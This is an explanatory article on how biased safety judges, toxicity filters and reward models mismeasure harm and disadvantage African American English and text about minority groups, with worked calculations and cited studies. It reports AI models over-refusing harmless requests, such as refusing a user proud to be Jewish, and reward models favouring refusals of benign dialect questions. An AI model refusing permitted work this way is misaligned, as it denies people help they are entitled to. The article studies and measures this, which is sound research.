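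A tester can detect this without human labels by scoring the two kinds of text separately. On texts that name a minority group, the judge flags 20.6% of A's outputs and 21.8% of B's. On other texts, it flags 2.8% of A's and 4.3% of B's. B does worse on both, and A's overall score is higher only because more of its outputs name a minority group. Readers can't see this if a benchmark publishes only the overall score.

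### What accuracy leaves out

These calculations are impossible if a judge's developer reports only its accuracy. *Safety-Flag*, published in September 2026, shows how much accuracy alone can leave out. It runs every judge on the same set of about 1,400 items, half harmful and half harmless, drawn from seven safety data sets. The last column below applies the flagged-share formula to a model whose outputs are 2% harmful.

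| Judge | Accuracy | FPR | Miss rate | Flagged share if p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 85.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 10.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% | 7.1% |

Llama flags 85% of harmless items, while OLMo misses 54% of harmful ones. Gemma and GPT-4.1 mini make a more useful comparison because their accuracy differs by only two points, yet the same model would score 28.5% with one and 7.1% with the other. Some of the harmless items come from a data set built to provoke false alarms, so the false positive rates on ordinary output are probably lower.

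Guard models had lower false positive rates on average than the general-purpose models, but their scores still need correcting. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items. ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. If either judge flags few responses, the tested model may be safe, or the judge may have missed the harm.

The error rates also depend on the prompt. *Safety-Flag* tested the effect of swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", using four models and three of the data sets. The swap reversed which kind of error was more common in four of the 12 combinations, all involving Gemma or OLMo. The benchmark gives no results by dialect or group, so its rates can't be used to correct the kinds of bias in the examples above.

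A highly accurate classifier can also lead researchers to false findings. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) ran Perspective on 448,000 comments that Jigsaw had released with human labels. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly flagged comments more often when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. This correlation was weak (0.12). When the researchers used Perspective's labels to study what predicts toxicity, they found that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic. When they used the human labels, they found no detectable relationship between likes and toxicity.

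### When one tool labels, filters and grades

A tester can find a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with independent labels. Circular evaluation, in which one tool labels the data, filters it and grades the result, removes that check. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Perspective filled all three roles. For example, Perspective labelled the training text for DExperts, a method for steering language models away from toxic text, and also graded the method's output.

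In the chatbot example, such a loop can improve the safety score without making the chatbot less harmful. Suppose the chatbot writes 20% of its outputs in AAE. Its overall flagged share is 0.80 × 6.5% + 0.20 × 16.3%, or 8.5%. The developer then uses the same judge to filter the training data and, as a result, the next version writes no AAE at all. The harmful share is still 2%, but the flagged share falls to 6.5%. The developer would report that harmful output had fallen by nearly a quarter, although the chatbot had only stopped writing AAE.

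*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) had human raters read text from language models that had gone through strong measures to reduce toxicity. Most of the samples that Perspective still scored as likely toxic were false positives, and the paper doubts that pushing automatic scores down further would make the text less toxic to human readers. The flagged-share formula predicts this result, because reducing harm removes correct flags but leaves the false alarms. With the SAE error rates, cutting the harmful share from 2% to 0.5% lowers the flagged share only from 6.5% to 5.4%, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 25% to 7%. To get the flagged share much lower than that, a developer has to make the model write less of the harmless text that the judge wrongly flags.

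Retraining a judge can also reorder models whose outputs have not changed. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues showed this by rescoring the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark from Stanford. (They also reported the 49% fall in toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, though the totals they list, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, imply 46%.)

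HELM had been running for only about six months, but the share of outputs that counted as toxic changed for 13 of the 37 models, which shifted the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models with the lowest toxicity hardly moved, so the ranking was least reliable in the middle and lower part of the table, where the differences between models were small.

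Retraining also makes comparisons between papers unfair. Researchers who propose a new way to reduce toxicity often copy the scores of older methods from earlier publications. One recent method, UDDIA, had a published score of 33.2% (the average toxicity of the most toxic of 25 completions for each prompt), but rescoring the same outputs lowered it to 23.6%. If researchers scored a rival method with the newer Perspective and copied the old 33.2% for UDDIA, the rival would look much better than it was. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend dating every score and rescoring old outputs before comparing them. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of texts each time to check whether the judge has changed. The same precaution would work for any hosted judge that replaces Perspective.

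### Correcting a score with human labels

The usual way to correct a score is to have people label a small subset of the outputs and compare their labels with the judge's. Lee and colleagues use the subset to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR, then apply the inverted formula. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

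Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is more direct. It measures how much the judge overstates harm in the labelled subset and subtracts that amount from the overall score. Suppose people label 500 randomly chosen AAE outputs from the chatbot and find 10 harmful, while the judge flags 82 of the same outputs. The judge overstates harm by 72 outputs in 500, or 14.4 percentage points. Subtracting this from the overall score of 16.3% gives 1.9%, close to the true 2%. A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts how much weight the judge's labels get, so that a poor judge has little influence.

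*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and proves that PPI is more precise than the inverted formula in large samples, and that no method can do better than PPI++ for yes-or-no labels under standard assumptions. The table applies the published formulas to the AAE example to show how much the choice of method matters, assuming 500 human labels and a very large number of outputs that only the judge has scored.

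| Method | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.2 points |
| Inverted formula | ±4.8 points |
| PPI | ±3.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.2 points |

The inverted formula is almost useless here because its margin of 4.8 points is more than twice the true value of 2%. PPI++ does much better, but the tester could get nearly the same precision by ignoring the judge and counting the harmful outputs among the 500. According to Shen and colleagues' analysis, this is because the judge's labels can reduce the estimate's variance by at most their squared correlation with the human labels. That limit is 18% for SAE but only 6% for AAE, because nine in ten AAE flags are wrong. The judge's bias therefore makes its labels less informative about AAE, and no correction can restore the missing information.

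Lee and colleagues give a condition under which the inverted formula beats human labels alone. If 2% of texts are harmful, a judge would have to classify roughly 98% of both the harmful and the harmless texts correctly to meet it. The condition is easier to meet when the harmful share is closer to half, but none of the seven language models they tested met it when judging which of two chatbot answers people preferred on the Chatbot Arena benchmark. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on an easier benchmark.

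Shen and colleagues made somewhat better use of a few labels by restricting the TPR and FPR to ranges that the labelled data make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. When they estimated the rates separately for texts on which the judge was more or less confident, the reduction rose to about 30% on a data set of unsafe chatbot responses. These improvements are useful, but they don't remove the basic limit on how much a poor judge can contribute.

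One important advantage of the inverted formula is that it works even when the labelled subset has a different share of harmful texts from the full set of outputs. PPI needs the two shares to match. A random sample of 500 contains only about 10 harmful texts, too few to measure the TPR well, so testers may want to add more. If half the labelled AAE texts were harmful, the judge would flag 47.5% of them and people would mark 50% as harmful. The judge would then seem to understate harm, and PPI would raise the estimate to 18.8%. The inverted formula would still give 2%, because it uses the judge's error rates and not the mix of texts. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

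Few researchers correct their results for classifier errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used automated classifiers to label text. Of these, 85% reported measures of the classifier's performance, but only one study made a correction.

### When the correction fails

Both the inverted formula and its margin of error divide by TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless text equally often. When J is small, the division magnifies every error in the estimated rates. In the chatbot example, J is 0.65 for AAE, so a one-point error in the FPR moves the estimate by about 1.5 points. In *Safety-Flag*, J is about 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the same error could move the estimate by 13 points.

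Applying one set of error rates to several models is even riskier, although it means people need to label only one model's outputs. If a tester measures the rates on model B's outputs and applies them to both models, the estimate for B is a correct 3%, but the estimate for A is 9.1% instead of 1%, so the correction widens the gap in the wrong direction. Pooling equal numbers of labelled outputs from both models gives 5.2% for A and −1.2% for B. A negative share is impossible, so the tester should realize that the rates don't fit.

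*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data. Language models judged answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, so the result looked certain but had the wrong sign. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

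Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the inverted formula then gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true gap. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two, before anyone relies on a corrected comparison. A small difference doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the data were consistent with an equal J for both models, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were practically tied. These tests measured correct answers instead of harm, but the same arithmetic applies to safety scores.

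Separate rates for each model may not be enough to correct for these biases, because a model's mix of topics and dialects can change from one test to the next. It is more robust to measure the rates for each kind of text, correct each part and then combine the results. In the example of models A and B, using an FPR of 20% for texts that name minority groups and 2% for the rest recovers the correct shares of 1% and 3%. Lee and colleagues propose this kind of split for features such as the length of a response. It works only if the tester has identified what causes the errors, so splitting by length would not correct for a judge that reacts to dialect.

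Some developers only need to know whether the harmful share is below a set limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts such a limit into a limit on the flagged share. For AAE in the chatbot example, a limit of 3% harmful becomes 15% + 0.65 × 3%, or about 17%, and the chatbot's 16.3% appears to pass. But the tester has only estimated the error rates, so the method lowers the limit to keep the chance of approving an unsafe model at 5%. With 500 random human labels and 10,000 judged outputs, the limit falls to about 14.2%. Even a model that never produced harm would be expected to score 15% and fail. With the SAE error rates and the same number of labels, the limit would be about 5.5%, which a harmless model could pass. A biased judge can thus make it impossible to show that a safe model is safe in one dialect.

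All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious for AAE because Sap and colleagues found that crowdworkers often mark harmless AAE tweets as offensive. Suppose the people who label the chatbot's outputs recognise all the harm but also mark 10% of harmless AAE outputs as harmful. They would label 11.8% of the AAE outputs harmful, and a perfect correction would move the estimate towards 11.8% instead of the true 2%. Collecting more labels from the same people would reduce the uncertainty around the estimate without removing this error.

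## Checking what the judge removes or discourages in training

A biased judge can also change the language model itself, because developers use judges to delete text before training, steer the model's outputs, and choose rewards and target answers. The finished model contains no record of these decisions, so tracing its behaviour back to the judge requires a log kept during training.

### Text deleted before training

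The best-documented case is C4, a collection of web pages that Google researchers built from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what this step removed.

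The list deleted about 30 million of 395 million pages. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 words and the surviving ones about 430, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. The researchers sorted 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual; others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample the researchers read, 22% of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

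The list deleted 42% of the pages estimated to be in AAE and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Nobody labelled the pages for harm, so these are removal rates, not false positive rates. They also depend on the 2016 dialect estimator, which responds partly to the -a spelling of the n-word. The list bans that spelling, so the true removal rate for AAE may be lower.

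The list also doesn't explain why C4 contains so little AAE. Only 0.07% of the surviving pages were in AAE, and the removal rates imply that the share would have been about 0.11% without the list. Most of the shortage came from what people publish on the web and what the earlier filters kept.

Developers now tend to use classifiers as well as word lists, but many don't describe them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training data published up to 2024. The developers of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo reported using toxicity classifiers. The developers of GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not state in their reports whether or how they filtered harmful text from the training data. Disclosure had become rarer over time. OLMo was an exception, since its developers had tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects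 of English.

*Apertus* (2025), which describes a more recent open model from Switzerland, used a fixed quota as the cut-off instead. It scored web pages in nine languages and deleted the 5% with the highest toxicity scores in each. A fixed quota guarantees false positives when harm is rarer than the quota. If 1% of the pages in a language are toxic, at least four in five of the deleted pages must be harmless, however good the classifier is. If the classifier overrates the toxicity of one group's text, that text will make up much of what is deleted.

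Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on Common Crawl pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The table shows their results for people from Western countries.

| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
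| Classifier used for OLMo's data | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed more mentions of women, though the developers may have intended some of this, since the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor. The last two filters select for writing quality rather than screen for harm, and they removed far more text than the others, so a developer who logs only the toxicity filter would miss most of the deletions. These quality filters can't replace a toxicity filter, because the Wikipedia version kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the other filters had flagged.

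*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit that also covers guard models. Among sentences that at least one of the audit's four filters had flagged, the Shutterstock word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% and 21.5%, and Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. A high rate on this measure can go with a low rate across all sentences. If the filters together flag 10 of every 1,000 sentences about a group, and the word list flags eight of those 10, its rate is 80% even though it flags only 0.8% of all the sentences. The audit therefore shows that several systems treat the two groups' flagged text differently, but not how often they flag harmless text about either group.

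Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. This figure doesn't measure the share of flags that were wrong, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students could keep a text they considered somewhat harmful if they thought deleting it would do more harm.

### What filtering does to the trained model

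To show that deleted text matters, researchers have to train a model without it and measure how well the model handles similar text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives every token that actually comes next a probability of 1 in 50, its perplexity is 50. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean. Many papers instead report the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so an increase of 0.1 in the loss raises perplexity by about 10%.

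*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a DeepMind paper, trained copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 after deleting pages that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective. The strictest threshold left 22% of the pages. It raised the loss by 0.17 on pages that scored below 0.1 (an increase of about 19% in perplexity) and by 0.9 on pages that scored 0.5 or above (an increase of nearly 150%).

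The effect also differed by group. Without the filter, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414). Filtering raised both losses, but more for women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans) and the largest increase after it. A developer who compared only the final losses might have missed this, so it is more useful to compare how much each group's loss changed.

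Even before filtering, the model predicted AAE tweets less well than white-aligned ones, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77, or perplexities of about 252 and 118, and filtering widened the gap. This is direct experimental evidence that filtering by toxicity score can make a model worse at a minority dialect. But it comes from one small model from 2021, and the strictest filter deleted 78% of the pages, far more than the Apertus team's 5%. A developer repeating the test should also train a copy on a random set of pages as large as the filtered set, to separate the effect of the judge's choices from that of having less text.

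For every deleted page, the developer should log the source, the filter and its version, the score or word that triggered the deletion, and any dialect estimate or identity terms. The developer can then compare removal rates by group and have people read samples of both deleted and surviving pages. Both samples are needed to estimate the FPR, the share of harmless pages that the filter deletes. Suppose a filter deletes 400 of 1,000 AAE pages, and readers find 70 harmless pages in a sample of 100 deleted pages and 95 in a sample of 100 surviving pages. The filter has deleted about 280 harmless pages and kept about 570, so its FPR is about 33%. The deleted sample alone would show only that about 70% of the deletions were mistakes.

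### Outputs steered away from high scores

Around 2020, researchers developed several ways to make an existing language model less toxic without retraining it from scratch. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested four of them on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One method, DAPT, gives the model extra training on text labelled non-toxic. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text, and GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on toxicity labels. The simplest method generates 10 versions and returns the one with the lowest toxicity score. All four methods used comments released by Jigsaw to determine what counts as toxic.

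The researchers measured perplexity on harmless AAE tweets, human-written SAE versions of those tweets, and a separate set of tweets that named minority groups. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the SAE tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets naming minority groups. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on the AAE tweets.

Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on SAE. The ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased the strength of detoxification with GeDi, but that figure comes from an extreme setting and doesn't represent the method's normal effect. Perplexity is also a harsh measure for GeDi. It was nearly infinite at the default strength, and the researchers used a setting 100 times weaker for their main comparison.

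Crowdworkers also saw the damage when they compared continuations from the original and detoxified models for 50 AAE and 50 SAE prompts. Every method reduced toxicity, but the detoxified models did worse on AAE prompts for topic, fluency and style. Raters chose GeDi's continuation as more on-topic half as often for AAE prompts as for SAE prompts.

Xu and colleagues blame the training data, in which toxic labels are too common on AAE and on text that names minorities. That is plausible, but confirming it would require running the same method with the original labels and with corrected ones, which they didn't do. Some of the damage could come from training the classifiers on news comments and testing them on tweets. The experiment does establish that these methods harmed AAE more than SAE.

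The DeepMind team checked whether a dialect gap in automatic scores also appeared in human ratings. They gave their models AAE and white-aligned tweets as prompts, and Perspective scored 25 continuations of each. For the unfiltered model, at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for 72% of the AAE prompts and 59% of the white-aligned ones. For the model with the strictest training filter, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters gave the unfiltered model's continuations average toxicity scores of 0.11 for AAE prompts and 0.10 for white-aligned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the filtered model, the averages were 0.02 and 0.04.

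Perspective's scores therefore showed a dialect gap that the raters' scores did not. With only 100 samples for each model and dialect, and standard errors of up to 0.04, the ratings can't rule out a small difference. But they are a reason to distrust the gap in Perspective's scores, especially because Perspective was also used to select the training text, which makes the evaluation circular. Identity terms caused many of the remaining flags. Of the filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

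A small change in perplexity doesn't prove that steering is harmless. For filters that reject finished outputs, the DeepMind team proved a limit on how much the loss can rise. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε) ÷ n. If a filter rejects 99% of a model's attempts to write a particular 100-token paragraph about women, users will hardly ever see that paragraph, but the loss on it rises by at most 0.046 per token, which raises perplexity by less than 5%.

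The developer should save both accepted and rejected outputs, with their scores and the steering strength. The most useful comparisons are the rejection rate for harmless outputs in each dialect or about each group, and the change in perplexity on matched texts at several steering strengths. People should also rate a sample of outputs from each group without seeing the judge's scores.

### Replies marked down by a reward model

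Mire and colleagues tested 17 models that can serve as reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. They used 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse reply, leaving out examples with computer code. They used published rules to turn both prompts and replies into AAE. Some rules change grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and others change spelling to reflect pronunciation.

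A reward model is accurate on an item if it scores the better reply higher. All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by one to seven percentage points and by about four on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Average accuracy on the SAE versions was 78%, so a four-point drop means nearly a fifth more mistakes.

Some mistakes would teach a model to refuse harmless requests. For the question "What identity theft?" (meaning "What is identity theft?"), one model scored a refusal above a correct explanation. Others scored refusals higher for a question about where to have a sick dog put down and for one about how to "kill the lights" in a room. They scored the helpful replies higher in SAE. Other mistakes favored harmful replies. One model preferred instructions for killing someone to a refusal, and another preferred a reply that gave away a partner's phone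 PIN. Mire and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they can't show which kind of error is more common.

The team also compared the scores for the same reply in the two dialects. On the machine-made pairs, all 17 models gave SAE replies higher scores on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). This was true even when the prompt was in AAE, where effect sizes ranged from 0.34 to 0.85, slightly below the 0.39 to 0.96 for SAE prompts. Training on these scores would push a chatbot to answer in SAE whichever dialect the user wrote in.

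Not every user would object, since Finch and others (2025), whom Mire and colleagues cite, found that AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less desirable than one that used SAE. The lower accuracy is a clearer fault because it affects whether a reply is correct or safe, not only how it sounds.

Results on natural language were mixed. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of AAE texts and SAE versions written by people. Of the 17 models, six significantly favoured SAE, nine favoured AAE and two showed no clear preference. Five of the 17 are chatbots tuned directly on human preferences. Among the other 12, which are dedicated reward models, five favoured SAE and five favoured AAE. The texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so they are not a good test of how the models score chatbot replies either.

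The machine-made AAE in the published examples contains misspellings such as "uploat" for "upload" and "divusity" for "diversity", and it is reasonable for a reward model to score misspelled words lower. In one supposed failure, the correct reply, that 45 divided by 9 is 5, became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which is hard to read without the "is". The model scored the wrong answer, 22.5, higher. AAE speakers had rated text from the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The drop in accuracy could therefore reflect bad spelling as well as dialect, and testing SAE text with random typos would help to separate the two.

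Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models on reasoning problems in both dialects, keeping the answer the same. Eight scored the two dialects significantly differently, but the differences were small and the favoured dialect depended on the task. On average, the models favoured SAE for algorithm problems and AAE for logic and planning.

### Whether a biased reward changes the model

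Yang's result doesn't show what a language model would learn, because training compares replies to the same prompt. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) analyses how errors in human ratings pass through a reward model into a language model. It uses a standard formula for an ideal training method that raises rewards but penalises the model for moving away from where it started. If λ is the strength of that penalty, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(d ÷ λ), where d is the difference between their rewards. If a reward model scores every reply to an AAE prompt one point lower, these differences stay the same, so the lower scores don't change which replies training favours.

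A penalty on one kind of reply can have a large effect. Suppose a model refuses one harmless request in ten, so the odds of refusal are 1 to 9, and λ is 0.5. If the reward model scores an answer one point above a refusal for requests in SAE, training multiplies the odds of refusal by e^−2, and the refusal rate falls to 1.5%. If it scores the answer one point below the refusal for the same requests in AAE, the odds rise by a factor of e^2, and the refusal rate reaches 45%. Actual training rarely reaches this ideal result, but the example shows why an audit should measure the score of a good answer minus the score of a refusal for harmless requests from each group.

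Experiments have confirmed that a reward model's biases reach the language model trained with it, but they tested biases other than dialect. *BiasReducer* (2026) corrected a reward model that favoured long and flattering replies, then used the original and corrected versions to train two small language models. Training with the corrected version made replies less wordy and flattering without lowering their quality. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang trained a language model on the rewards they measured, so the effect of a dialect penalty on a trained model is still an inference.

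*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a design that could test this. The design adds controlled amounts of gender bias to preference labels for hiring cases, trains reward models on those labels, and uses the reward models to choose what a language model learns from. Replacing gender with dialect would show how large a dialect penalty has to be before the language model's behaviour changes.

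A developer can run a simpler check before training by scoring each prompt and reply in all four combinations of AAE and SAE, using versions written by AAE speakers. The developer should log the score of every reply the reward model compares and whether that reply was a refusal. If answers outscore refusals by a smaller margin on one group's harmless requests, the developer has found a likely cause of over-refusal before the model learns to over-refuse.

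### How labels can teach refusal

Developers can also teach refusal directly, by writing or generating a refusal as the target answer for every prompt a judge flags. Suppose a training set has 1,000 prompts that name a minority group and 1,000 that do not. Each half contains 50 harmful prompts, and the judge flags 80% of them. Its FPR is 20% for prompts that name the group and 2% for the others.

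| | Harmful prompts with a refusal | Harmless prompts with a refusal | All prompts with a refusal | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the group | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 23.0% | 83% |
| Do not name it | 40 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 5.9% | 32% |

A harmless prompt is ten times as likely to have a refusal as its target answer if it names the group. Overall, prompts that name the group have refusals as targets almost four times as often as other prompts, although harm is equally common in both sets. The group's name therefore helps the model predict the target answer.

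An overall check could easily miss this. If only 1% of the harmless prompts in a training set name the group, 2.2% of all harmless prompts have a mistaken refusal, compared with 2% if the judge treated everyone equally.

The trained model won't necessarily refuse at the same rates. It may learn to ignore the group's name if it has seen enough good answers about the group elsewhere, or it may extend the pattern to related words that the judge never flagged. But there is experimental evidence that a few refusals can teach a model to react to superficial clues. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, then tested it on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", that resemble harmful ones.

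When the target answers opened with a stock refusal and then explained it, Llama fully answered only 39% of the harmless prompts. When the researchers removed the refusal and kept the explanation, Llama answered 71%, and Mistral-7B improved from 49% to 75%. The change reduced safety only slightly. Llama's rate of complying with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. When the explanation named the specific danger, Llama answered 80% of the harmless prompts.

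The safety examples came from a data set of unsafe requests, so the model became too cautious even without wrong flags. Kim and Kim didn't report results by social group or add mistaken labels. Their experiment supports the link between refusal targets and over-refusal, but not the claim that a biased judge leads to more refusals for one group. Someone could test that claim by training two copies of a small model on the same prompts, one with correct labels and one with the error rates in the table, and comparing their refusals on new harmless prompts.

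A developer can check the training set for bias. For each prompt, the developer should log the judge's verdict, version and threshold, whether a person reviewed it, the dialect or group involved, and whether the target answer is a refusal. People should then label a random sample of prompts from each group as harmful or harmless without seeing the target answers. The share of harmless prompts paired with a refusal should be about the same for every group. If it isn't, the developer can correct the target answers.

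## Measuring unequal refusals

A developer can look for mislabelled refusals in the training set, but everyone else has to send requests to the finished model and count how many it refuses. The counts are easy to misread, because a refusal is a mistake when the request is harmless and correct when it is hateful.

### Three separate questions

| Question | Measure | A higher figure means |
|---|---|---|
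| Does the model refuse harmless requests about a group? | Share of harmless requests refused, by the group mentioned | More over-refusal |
| Does it refuse harmless requests from a group's members? | Share of the same harmless requests refused, by the user's dialect or stated identity | More over-refusal |
| Does it answer hateful requests against a group? | Share of hateful requests that get a harmful answer, by the group targeted | Weaker protection |

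A single refusal rate for "Jewish" could mix questions about the history of antisemitism, Jewish users' requests for bread recipes, and requests for antisemitic jokes, which the model should refuse.

Pooling harmless and hateful prompts can also make a model appear to treat groups unequally when it doesn't. In an invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 prompts about each of two groups. For group A, 600 are hateful and 400 harmless, while for group B, 300 are hateful and 700 harmless. The model refuses 80% of hateful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. It therefore refuses 50% of all prompts about group A but 27.5% of those about group B.

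Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, correct for this by recalculating each group's refusal rate as if its prompts had the same mix as the whole benchmark:

adjusted rate = (refusal rate on the group's hateful prompts × overall hateful share) + (refusal rate on its harmless prompts × overall harmless share)

In the example, 45% of all prompts are hateful, so the adjusted rate is 0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 5%, or 38.75%, for both groups. The observed rate minus the adjusted rate, which they call Δ, is the part of the observed rate that comes from the group's mix of prompts. It is +11.25 points for group A and −11.25 for group B. In the caption of their results table, they call a positive Δ over-protection, but under their formula it shows only that a larger share of the group's prompts were of the kind the model tends to refuse. In that table Δ never exceeds 1.2 points,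 because the benchmark is split almost evenly between toxic and harmless prompts.

The adjusted rate still combines correct refusals with mistaken ones, so a tester should also report the rates on harmless and hateful prompts separately. The adjustment doesn't correct for differences among harmless prompts, so if those about one group are closer to the borderline, the tester needs a counterfactual test.

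### Over-refusal and harmful answers

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models (their tables list 22) on four English benchmarks. OR-Bench consists mostly of harmless requests that sound harmful, and XSTest pairs harmless prompts with similar harmful ones. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about 13 groups, and BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table shows the results for four models on OR-Bench, using the Llama judge's labels.

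| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures are independent, but the result depends heavily on one model and one benchmark. Leaving out Airavata, an Indian model, changes the correlation on the published OR-Bench figures to about −0.4. On the ToxiGen figures it is about +0.7, because several weak models made both kinds of mistake. One rate therefore can't safely be inferred from the other, so an audit has to measure both.

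The two judges agreed closely on refusals, with a correlation of 0.99 between their over-refusal rates. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, their rates were 8.6% and 8.7%. For harmful answers the correlation was only 0.36, and their rates for the same model were 0.11% and 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about partial help and answers with a disclaimer.

One author also checked 50 XSTest responses by hand and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. The paper says the judges disagreed on all 50, which can't be right, because the author could then have agreed with only one judge on each response. Both judges were among the models tested, so each graded some of its own answers.

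### Harmless requests about a group

Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of ToxiGen's harmless statements about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of the harmless statements overall. In one published example, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, with the explanation that its reply might seem discriminatory. This refusal closely resembles the error Jigsaw found with "I am a gay man".

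These rates probably overstate what users would experience. ToxiGen's items are statements, not requests, so it isn't always clear what a helpful reply would be. Some statements labelled harmless may be veiled hate, which would make refusing them correct. On BOLD, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.5% of prompts.

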